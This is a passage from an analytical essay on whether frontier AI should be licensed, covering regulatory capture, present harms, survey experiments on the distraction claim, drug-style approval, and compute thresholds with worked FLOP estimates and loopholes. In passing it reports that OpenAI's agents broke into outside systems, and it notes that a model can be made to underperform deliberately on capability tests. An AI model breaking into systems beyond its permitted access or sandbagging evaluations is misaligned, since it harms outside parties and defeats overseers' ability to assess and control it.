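They are also sceptical of creating a single AI regulator. Existing agencies know their industries, and the FDA had already approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. A new body would struggle to use that expertise without duplicating it, and it would need technical staff whom governments find hard to hire and keep. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a summary of the same research, warns that such a "super-regulator" could have redundant or conflicting powers. Overlapping duties would raise compliance costs, and a regulator short of experts would depend more on the companies it regulates.

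Relying on existing agencies also has a weakness, because none is the obvious regulator for a model that can write code, give medical advice and help someone modify a pathogen. The FDA can test a device for the purpose its maker declares, but a frontier model has no single purpose, and Guha and colleagues themselves doubt that the FDA's approach would suit one.

Rejecting licensing does not prevent capture either. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, under which special interests can capture "state intervention in any of its forms". Under that definition, a company that persuades lawmakers to abandon a useful rule has captured policy just as much as one that obtains a rule only it can meet, so critics' concern about the lobbying power of large AI companies applies to both.

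### One model behind many products

Narayanan and Kapoor list five harms from concentration. The first is weaker security, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a model used by thousands of apps can exploit them all. The second is that one model could make the same mistake everywhere. In their example, every employer rejects the same job applicant because they all use the same screening tool.

Suppose five employers use unrelated screening tools, each of which wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is one in 100,000. If all five use the same tool in the same way, the average error rate is unchanged, but one good applicant in ten is rejected by all five and has nowhere else to apply.

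They also worry that a few developers could decide what people may discuss with chatbots, and that the opinions those chatbots express could influence a large share of the public. Their last concern is that licensed companies could gain more power over policy by dismissing critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology.

All five harms are plausible, but licensing need not be their main cause. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that GPT-3.5 was already running thousands of apps, at a time when the United States had no licensing law. Customers had chosen the same model without a regulator limiting their options. Licensing would worsen the harms only to the extent that it removed models customers would otherwise have used.

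Open weights would not automatically provide variety either. If thousands of companies download the same model, they share its flaws, and the developer cannot fix every copy. These risks fall when companies actually use a range of different models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a similar approach, in which academics, companies and non-profit groups all build and evaluate advanced models.

Guha and colleagues also observe that women and racial minorities are already underrepresented in AI, and warn that a policy favouring existing institutions could reinforce this. One co-author, Deborah Raji, is an AI ethics researcher who signed the Joint Statement. This concern gives her a reason to care about entry barriers that has little to do with startup profits.

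Supporters of licensing can accept much of this and still want fewer developers, because a small group is easier to supervise and gives thieves fewer places to steal a dangerous model from. The two sides disagree about whether it is more dangerous for one company's model to be used almost everywhere or for many people to have dangerous models. Concentration seems the more serious problem with biased hiring tools, but if a model can help make a biological weapon, each extra developer gives attackers another chance, and having a variety of models doesn't reduce that risk.

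### What OpenAI asked for later

Many critics were suspicious of licensing because OpenAI had proposed it. But OpenAI later stopped asking for it, which might seem surprising if the company saw a licence as a way to keep rivals out.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*). The hearing was about competition with China, and he made no notable reference to AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

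OpenAI moved back towards regulation in June 2026, when its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that the most capable models undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments" was an explicit limit on its role. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks.

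Under this plan, the imaginary Northmoor could still publish its weights in October despite its poor test result in August. It would have to disclose the evaluators' findings and explain how it had responded, and it might face other penalties if it had neglected its safety duties. But no official could hold back the release merely because of that result, so the plan does not amount to licensing.

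On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress to adopt mandatory national AI rules before it adjourned. His post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He did not ask for licences. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists mandatory alignment tests before deployment among the company's requests, but Lehane's post describes such a test only as a step OpenAI had introduced for its own model, GPT-6 Astra.

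Lehane wanted governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he did not say who would enforce them. If an authority could stop a company from training a model until it had met the bar, the company would in effect need a licence.

NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* called the September request a reversal, and reported that critics close to the White House saw it as an attempt to protect the companies' dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. Other explanations are possible. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into outside systems, which gave the company more reason to fear its own models and a reputation to repair. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Self-interest is a weak explanation for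 any one of OpenAI's positions because it can explain them all, from asking for licences in 2023 to asking for a light touch in 2025 and binding rules in 2026.

Lehane wanted the rules to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt startups, and he warned against "entrenching incumbents". If Congress wrote the law that way, the direct costs would at first fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals, contrary to what the critics feared.

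But he also predicted that other developers' models, including open ones, would increasingly approach the capabilities of 2026's frontier models. A rule based on a fixed level of capability would then begin to cover smaller companies. Congress could keep raising the level to exempt them, but the rule would then stop covering models as dangerous as those of 2026 simply because better ones existed.

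## Whether frontier rules neglect present harms

AI ethics researchers objected that licensing would regulate the wrong systems, even if it cost small companies nothing. While senators discussed models that might one day help someone start a pandemic, police forces, employers and insurers were already using much simpler software to make decisions about people, sometimes with serious consequences.

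These researchers made the argument before Altman testified. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people soon signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter cited a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", but the researchers who wrote it disowned the campaign.

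In a reply on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but complained that it ignored harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading prejudice and misinformation, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. The researchers wanted developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products generate. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also found it unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

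Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, similarly said in the institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast, DC Doesn't* that fear-mongering about future harms could distract from what lawmakers could do immediately. She and Amba Kak later complained in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* that discussions of AI were often "far removed" from how people use it.

Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender, another "Stochastic Parrots" researcher, went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They accused AI companies of using talk of extinction to misdirect regulators. They also wrote that language models cannot reason and called the idea of powerful machines going rogue a fantasy. That part has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems by September 2026, but the case about present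 harms does not depend on it.

The critics' argument combines three claims that need different evidence: systems far below the frontier already do serious harm, talk of catastrophe draws attention away from this harm, and a licence designed for future dangers would not affect today's users of harmful systems.

### Harms below the frontier

*Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights* (Hickok and Hu, 2024) describes the arrest of Randal Reid, a Black man. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested him for a theft in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A sheriff's office there had used commercial face-recognition software on footage of a Black man stealing designer purses, and the software wrongly identified the thief as Reid. He spent a week in jail and thousands of dollars on legal and other fees before the office admitted its mistake.

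Most of the 2023 proposals covered only highly capable general-purpose models, so they would not have helped Reid. The exception was the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which might have required the developer of the face-recognition software to test the product and manage its risks.

Even that might not have prevented the arrest, because accurate software still produces false matches in a large search. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, and a sheriff compares a suspect with ten million photographs, the program will pick out ten innocent people on average. A deputy could arrest one of them even if the developer had met a demanding standard. To protect people like Reid, a law would have to regulate what the police do with a match, for instance by requiring other evidence before an arrest.

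Software for detecting benefits fraud shows the same gap. A hypothetical welfare office has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are cheating. Its program catches 900 of the cheats and wrongly flags 4,950 honest claimants, or 5% of them. About 85% of the people it flags are innocent, even though it classifies roughly 95% of all claimants correctly. If the office automatically stops payments to everyone flagged, thousands of honest people lose their income. A program like this could run on an ordinary office computer, so its developer would fall far below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

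Supporters of frontier licensing could reply that they never meant it to address present harms. Congress could pass both a frontier law and a face-recognition law, and existing civil-rights laws would still apply to frontier models and face-recognition systems alike. The gap in frontier licensing is a reason to pass other laws, but it is a reason to reject licensing only if licensing would make those other laws less likely to pass.

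The gap also narrows when organisations build their tools on frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a defence of pre-market approval for frontier AI, cites a study that found covert stereotypes about African Americans in language models, more negative than any that experimenters had recorded in people. If the imaginary welfare office used such a model to read claimants' letters, its decisions could reflect the same prejudice. A licensing authority could protect claimants at many offices at once, but only if it tested models for prejudice as well as for help with pathogens. A model that passed could still cause harm after an office adapted it.

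A frontier licence could also meet some of DAIR's demands. An authority could require companies to disclose their training data as a condition of the licence, and could refuse a licence to a company that mistreated the workers who label its data. Several of the harms on DAIR's list come from the companies building the largest models, so a rule limited to those companies need not neglect those harms. DAIR's researchers mainly disliked the attention to hypothetical dangers, and a legislature could respond by changing the licence conditions without changing which models need a licence.

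### Testing the distraction claim on the public

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment and a larger public role for technology executives. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper disputes both, arguing that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment and that more investment would not necessarily make anyone forget about discrimination. But it concedes that executives could distract the public by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation, and that warnings could also distract the public if they concern only future systems and explicitly play down present harms.

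In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings affect ordinary people, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered their hypotheses in advance.

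Participants were randomly assigned to see five news headlines, with opening text, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, or to a control group that saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, ChatGPT rewrote real headlines to sound like the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms and, in the later studies, how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

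Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines would make people less worried about immediate harms, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
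|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

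The p-value measures how surprising a change would be if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because many comparisons will produce some differences by chance. Only the rise in Study 1 clearly meets that threshold, and it goes against the distraction claim.

The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after the adjustment, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But Study 3 did not reproduce it. The reported figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a small drop at most. Study 3 probably deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every harm instead of one chosen at random.

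Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of both about equally. Five frightening headlines evidently did not displace people's existing worries, although months of similar coverage might.

### Whether Congress was distracted

A survey experiment cannot show how legislators divide their time or how funders divide their money. A participant can give high ratings to both discrimination and extinction, but a senator who spends an afternoon on extinction has to hold the hearing on discrimination another day, and a grant for one kind of research leaves less for the rest. The same article could therefore make a voter more worried about both and still shift a committee's time from one to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*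 (2026), a literature review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves the question about institutions open.

Events in Congress give the critics some support. The Senate held nine private "AI Insight Forums" in 2023. Ryan-Mosely, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, reported that executives from large technology companies dominated the guest list for the first one, although Deborah Raji was also there. Early coverage of it focused on Musk's fear of "civilizational risks". Another forum, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", according to *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023). Haven's institute, Data & Society, studies AI's social effects. Leach (2026) found in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that witnesses from the technology industry also predominated at the Senate Judiciary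 subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024.

In 2024, a group of senators published a plan for AI policy, and critics responded with a "Shadow Report" on issues it had largely overlooked. In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, Hendrix interviewed several of these critics, including Myers West, who was unimpressed by the plan.

This is good evidence that companies had better access to Congress than their critics did. It is weaker evidence that fear of extinction caused the neglect, because executives could have filled the same seats and talked only about jobs or competition with China. Congress had also failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law before anyone in the Senate proposed licensing AI, and those who warned of catastrophe did not get a licensing law either. Showing that the warnings drew attention away from present harms would require comparing hearings, investigations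 and grants before and after the spring of 2023, and estimating what would have happened without the warnings.

Some policymakers addressed both kinds of harm together. Blumenthal and Hawley put GPT-4 and facial recognition in the same framework, and advocacy groups praised Biden's order, which also set a reporting threshold for future models, for its attention to current harms. These examples suggest that politicians who worry about catastrophe do not have to neglect present harms, though they can.

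### Permission in advance, on other terms

AI Now and its allies were not opposed in principle to requiring permission in advance. On 10 August 2023, AI Now, Accountable Tech and the privacy organisation EPIC published a framework whose rules would in some ways be stricter than Altman's licence. Accountable Tech (2023) pointed out that the framework came out a day before a hacker convention hosted a mass "red teaming" event, where people would try to make AI systems misbehave. The three groups did not want governments to rely on such voluntary exercises.

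Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) says governments should enforce existing laws immediately, adopt simple prohibitions, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful. Accountable Tech and its partner groups suspected that industry leaders had asked for a new agency partly to delay action. They wanted outright bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition, fully automated hiring and firing, and remote biometric identification. The last ban would probably have barred the search that led to Reid's arrest.

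The burden of proof would apply to large AI models and to automated decision systems such as hiring tools. Before deployment, a company would have to document foreseeable harms, explain how it would reduce them, and show that the system works as advertised. Regulators could demand more tests or changes "before approval", and would then publish a version of the documents. The groups used drug regulation as a guide, but were "not necessarily" calling for a new FDA for AI.

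Approval of this kind is close to licensing under the definition used here. Northmoor would need approval to publish its weights in October, and so would the welfare office's supplier for its program. The supplier would have difficulty claiming that the program worked if most of the people the program accused were innocent. The groups' real disagreement with Altman was over which systems should need permission and who should set the tests.

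Their framework is also in tension with their warning against complex rules that overburden small businesses and their request for rules that are easy to administer. A ban on predictive policing might be easy to administer, but judging whether each hiring program, diagnostic tool and language model is safe enough to deploy would not be, because they accepted that each needs substantially different tests.

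### Where the drug comparison fits badly

A year later, after convening specialists in medicine, law and AI, the AI Now Institute examined the comparison with drugs more closely in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report neither endorses nor opposes a new agency. When asked whether AI needed its own FDA, many participants said no, "at least not in that exact form". But the institute concluded that approval before sale is potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, because companies have the strongest incentive to comply when they cannot otherwise sell the product. The FDA finds it much harder to act once a drug is on the market.

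AI Now also valued approval requirements because they force companies to study their products. American law has required evidence of drug safety since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and evidence of efficacy since 1962. Companies therefore had to study how well their drugs worked, and some of the results became public. The institute thought AI policy had concentrated on risk and neglected whether systems deliver the promised benefits, and the welfare office's program would fail a test of either.

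The comparison with drug approval works best when a product has a definite purpose. Before a drug trial, the company and the FDA agree on an end point, an outcome such as a smaller tumour that shows whether the drug works. For face-recognition software, a regulator could measure how often it matches the wrong person and whether the errors fall more heavily on Black people. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to set such an end point. AI Now therefore preferred to apply drug-style approval to finished applications and to look for other ways to regulate the underlying models, for example in the rules that protect the financial system from large failures. It still wanted developers to document those models, because people testing an application need to know what it was built from.

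Two other differences weaken the comparison even for applications. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas companies update software and feed it new data, so it can come to differ from the version officials examined. Doctors and insurers also provide a second check on drugs, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a bad one, and patients usually know what they are taking. By contrast, the sheriff's office chose the software that misidentified Reid, and Reid was jailed for the error.

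*Certified Safe* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about where to require approval. It recommends approval for frontier models, using the American system for certifying aircraft as its main example. A developer would need authorisation before a large training run. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and a test for each one. It could deploy the model only after passing those tests, and only under the regulator's conditions.

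The argument for starting at the frontier is largely practical. A regulator would have few applicants, and they all develop models in broadly similar stages. Like Smith's analysis, *Certified Safe* recommends approval before training begins, to guard against theft.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges problems that aircraft regulators mostly do not face. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe general-purpose model, or reliable experiments to prove that a model meets them. A developer might also use an unapproved model inside the company, where a rule about sales would not apply. And a threshold based on computing power might cover safe models.

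AI Now had the opposite worry about the threshold. In 2024 it pointed out that the 10^26 figure in Biden's order was just above the largest model then in use, so the reporting duty did not cover any system that could already be hurting people. It also argued that risk depends heavily on where an organisation uses a system. Reid's case supports that argument, but someone planning an attack with Northmoor's model would not need an employer or a police force to deploy it first.

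Frontier models are few but hard to test. Applications are easier to test, but there are so many that an authority approving them would need many more staff than one licensing a handful of laboratories. The FDA's budget in 2024 was $7.2 billion, about 17 times the 2023 budget of the Federal Trade Commission, which does much of the existing enforcement against AI companies. By one estimate, company fees funded 65% of the FDA's work, and AI Now feared that this gave the industry leverage over its regulator.

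AI Now conceded that the FDA's requirements also hinder competition between drug companies. Similar requirements for AI would probably have the same effect. A startup selling software to screen job applicants would not have needed a licence under Altman's proposal, but under the Zero Trust framework it would have to satisfy a regulator before its first sale.

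## Whether a computing cutoff identifies dangerous models

A compute threshold would exempt a startup like that, but it also has to cover the models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Even Microsoft and Altman doubted in 2023 that a fixed figure would cover those models for long, and some critics argued that the chosen figures had no scientific basis.

### How to estimate training compute

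A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the individual weights. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one.

For each token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per active parameter per token.

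Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weights model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in Biden's order.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

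6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 therefore falls below both thresholds. It used less than a tenth of Llama's training compute, although DeepSeek reported that it was the better model. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's line, but most of the operations counted would never have taken place.

Officials can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 would take about 5,300 such chips running for ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed. A cloud company could check a customer's total this way without seeing the model or its data.

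### Hooker's case against the thresholds

The fullest case against compute thresholds came from Hooker (2024), a computer scientist who ran the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she pointed out that neither Biden's order nor the AI Act gave a reason for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over some other figure. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but both problems also appear in models far below either threshold. When she wrote, only a handful of models crossed the EU's lower threshold, so the US and the EU were mainly regulating dangers they expected from future models.

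Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that draws on the essay, added that thresholds could divert people and money from near-term risks, much as AI ethics researchers had complained. Cohere had a commercial interest in where governments set the threshold, but most of Hooker's evidence is public and easy to check.

Some small models have overtaken larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which had about 22 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from an average of 39% to 77%.

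But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 4.2 × 10^23 needed to train a 176-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. A small model may therefore beat a large one because it was trained with more compute, which would be consistent with a link between compute and capability. Hooker's argument is stronger when she attributes the gains to cleaner data and better training methods, since those improve a model without adding to its compute.

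Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to its performance, mainly forecast how well it will predict the next piece of text, but a licensing authority needs to know when a model will be able to help with a pathogen. Hooker found that some abilities, such as writing code, have improved quite predictably with scale, but others erratically. Researchers also often derive these laws from fewer than 100 models, and policymakers need forecasts far beyond the range of that data.

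Biden's order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, but Hooker saw no sign that it was decidedly riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

### How compute and capability come apart

The most familiar problem with a compute cutoff is that algorithms improve. Suppose that each year researchers need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that, on optimistic assumptions, renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, and they cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together, these trends would give the following figures.

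| Years later | Compute needed for the same capability | Approximate cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $70 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $17 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $4 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $1 million |

After three years, the model would fall below the EU's threshold as well as the American one, and many more organisations could afford to train it.

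A threefold gain each year is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows the rate precisely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. If the halving time were 14 months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.7 × 10^25 three years later, still above the EU's line, but it would take only about 7 × 10^23 if the halving time were 5 months. Heim and Koessler add that few researchers have measured this rate, and that the result depends on how performance is measured.

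*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports this form of governance, concedes that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the measures it discusses.

Distillation also weakens the link, because a small model trained on a large one's outputs acquires much of its ability without the same expense.

A third way to separate the two is to use more computation when running the model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, even though its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. Such models do better on many tasks when they run for longer. The same model, with the same training compute, could therefore be harmless when run with little computation and dangerous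 when run with a lot.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long pass through its data. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. A threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model.

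This undercuts an argument for thresholds in Transformer's opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which was that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. The pattern may return, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI to use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch also thought the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so in this case spending was a better guide to progress than the size of the final training run.

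### Loopholes and counting rules

Some developers might use these techniques deliberately to stay below a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute developers could save. Reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, could cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. Expanding a smaller model into a larger one, instead of training the larger one from scratch, could save 20% to 76%. A developer willing to use 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer could usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100.

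Northmoor's planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is twice the American threshold. With a tenfold saving from distillation, Northmoor would need 2 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below that threshold. If it cut training a hundredfold and compensated by having the model reason longer over each answer, it would need 2 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU's threshold too. Answering millions of customers that way would be far too expensive, but someone with one dangerous question might pay for a slow answer. These figures are rough, because Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

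Lawmakers could close some loopholes by counting more computation toward the cutoff. Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust a model's total for reuse, expansion and computation at the time of use. They would also add fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data, once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so someone could still add a dangerous skill without reaching that threshold.

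People disagree about whether compute used outside the main training run should count toward the total. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, which leaves the model below 10^26. They argued that later training usually took very little compute and that measuring it repeatedly would be impractical. A recital in the AI Act suggests including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, which would bring the model's total to 1.1 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 observers thought post-training took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, so including it had begun to make a noticeable difference to the total.

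A cutoff also depends on which compute developers have to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting abandoned branches, repeated computations and the models used to teach others through distillation, because developers could otherwise leave out large parts of their work. But it would exclude openly available resources. If those include open-weights models, a developer could distil one without counting the compute used to train it.

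Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model trained below the threshold should count as covered if the company used a covered model to invent its more efficient design. Legislators would have to write an answer into law, and each state might choose differently. Every such refinement makes the compute count reflect what developers do more accurately, but also makes it harder to administer, even though simplicity was the main attraction of counting compute.

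A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 above 10^25 and none above 10^26 at the end of 2024. One large laboratory might account for a dozen models, so the number of companies would be smaller. Even so, an authority that planned to license a handful of systems would receive far more applications, many for models no longer near the frontier.

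Raising the threshold would cut the number of applications but miss more of the efficient new models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

### What a first filter can do

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They call training compute "only a crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to make it more capable, which tends to make it riskier, though none of these links is reliable. But they want to use compute only to choose which models deserve a closer look, and they think Hooker's criticism neglected this limited role.

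Compute has advantages over the alternatives as a cutoff. It is known before training starts and easy to calculate, and outsiders can verify it without learning trade secrets. A company can also deliberately do badly on a capability test and still have a powerful model, but using less training compute with the same algorithms makes the model itself worse.

Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and assesses the ecological risk more fully only if it does.

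One part of Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds has held up poorly. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought post-training improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. OpenAI released o1-mini within weeks of their last revision in August 2024. It beat larger models only in some fields, so it didn't refute their predictions outright, but the change was hardly gradual.

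Their defence also gives only limited support to licensing, because they argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A duty to notify officials or test a model meets that standard. A licence to train is harder to justify because there is no model to test yet, and the authority has little besides compute on which to base its decision. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting the weights from theft, so a training licence that required only good security might be defensible. A licence to release a model fits their argument better, since the authority could base its decision on test results.

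Opponents sometimes call compute thresholds arbitrary when they have shown only that the thresholds are imprecise. Hooker herself mentions the blood-alcohol limit for drivers, 0.08% in most American states, as a fixed cutoff that works. That limit is imprecise, since some drivers just below it are more dangerous than others just above it, and nothing special happens at exactly 0.08%. But researchers have measured how much each drink raises the risk of a crash, so a legislator can say roughly how much danger a limit of 0.08% allows.

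Training compute is related to capability, as blood alcohol is to impaired driving, so a threshold based on it isn't arbitrary in the way that one based on a model's name would be. The exact level is harder to justify, because Hooker was right that no one had measured how much more dangerous a model becomes between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold can also go out of date in two or three years, whereas alcohol affects drivers much as it did thirty years ago.

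Hooker proposed thresholds that adjust automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that includes specialised tests and perhaps compute, then examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep the rules near the frontier and cover some models already in use. But a ranking shows only relative risk, so officials would examine some models even in a year when all of them were safe. Adding weak models would also increase the number examined. If 100 companies each released one model, officials would examine at most ten, but if hobbyists released another 900 weak models, officials might examine 100 even though the danger had not increased.

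Heim and Koessler discuss a simpler version, in which the threshold stays a fixed factor below the largest training run so far. Developers would know before training whether the threshold covered their model. This rule would still miss a dangerous model that needed little compute, and it would gradually exempt older models from scrutiny even if they were no safer than before.

### What could replace compute

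California nearly adopted a compute threshold in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety plans and reasonable care from developers of models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. To account for better algorithms, an earlier draft covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

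He then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as a first filter. They compared several kinds of test and recommended that lawmakers choose one to suit the purpose of the law.

| What the test measures | When the developer knows the result | What it can miss |
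|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient or distilled models |
| Dangerous capabilities | During or after training | Abilities the testers fail to bring out |
| Number of users | After release | Dangerous models with few users |
| Size of the company | Before training | Small companies with powerful models |

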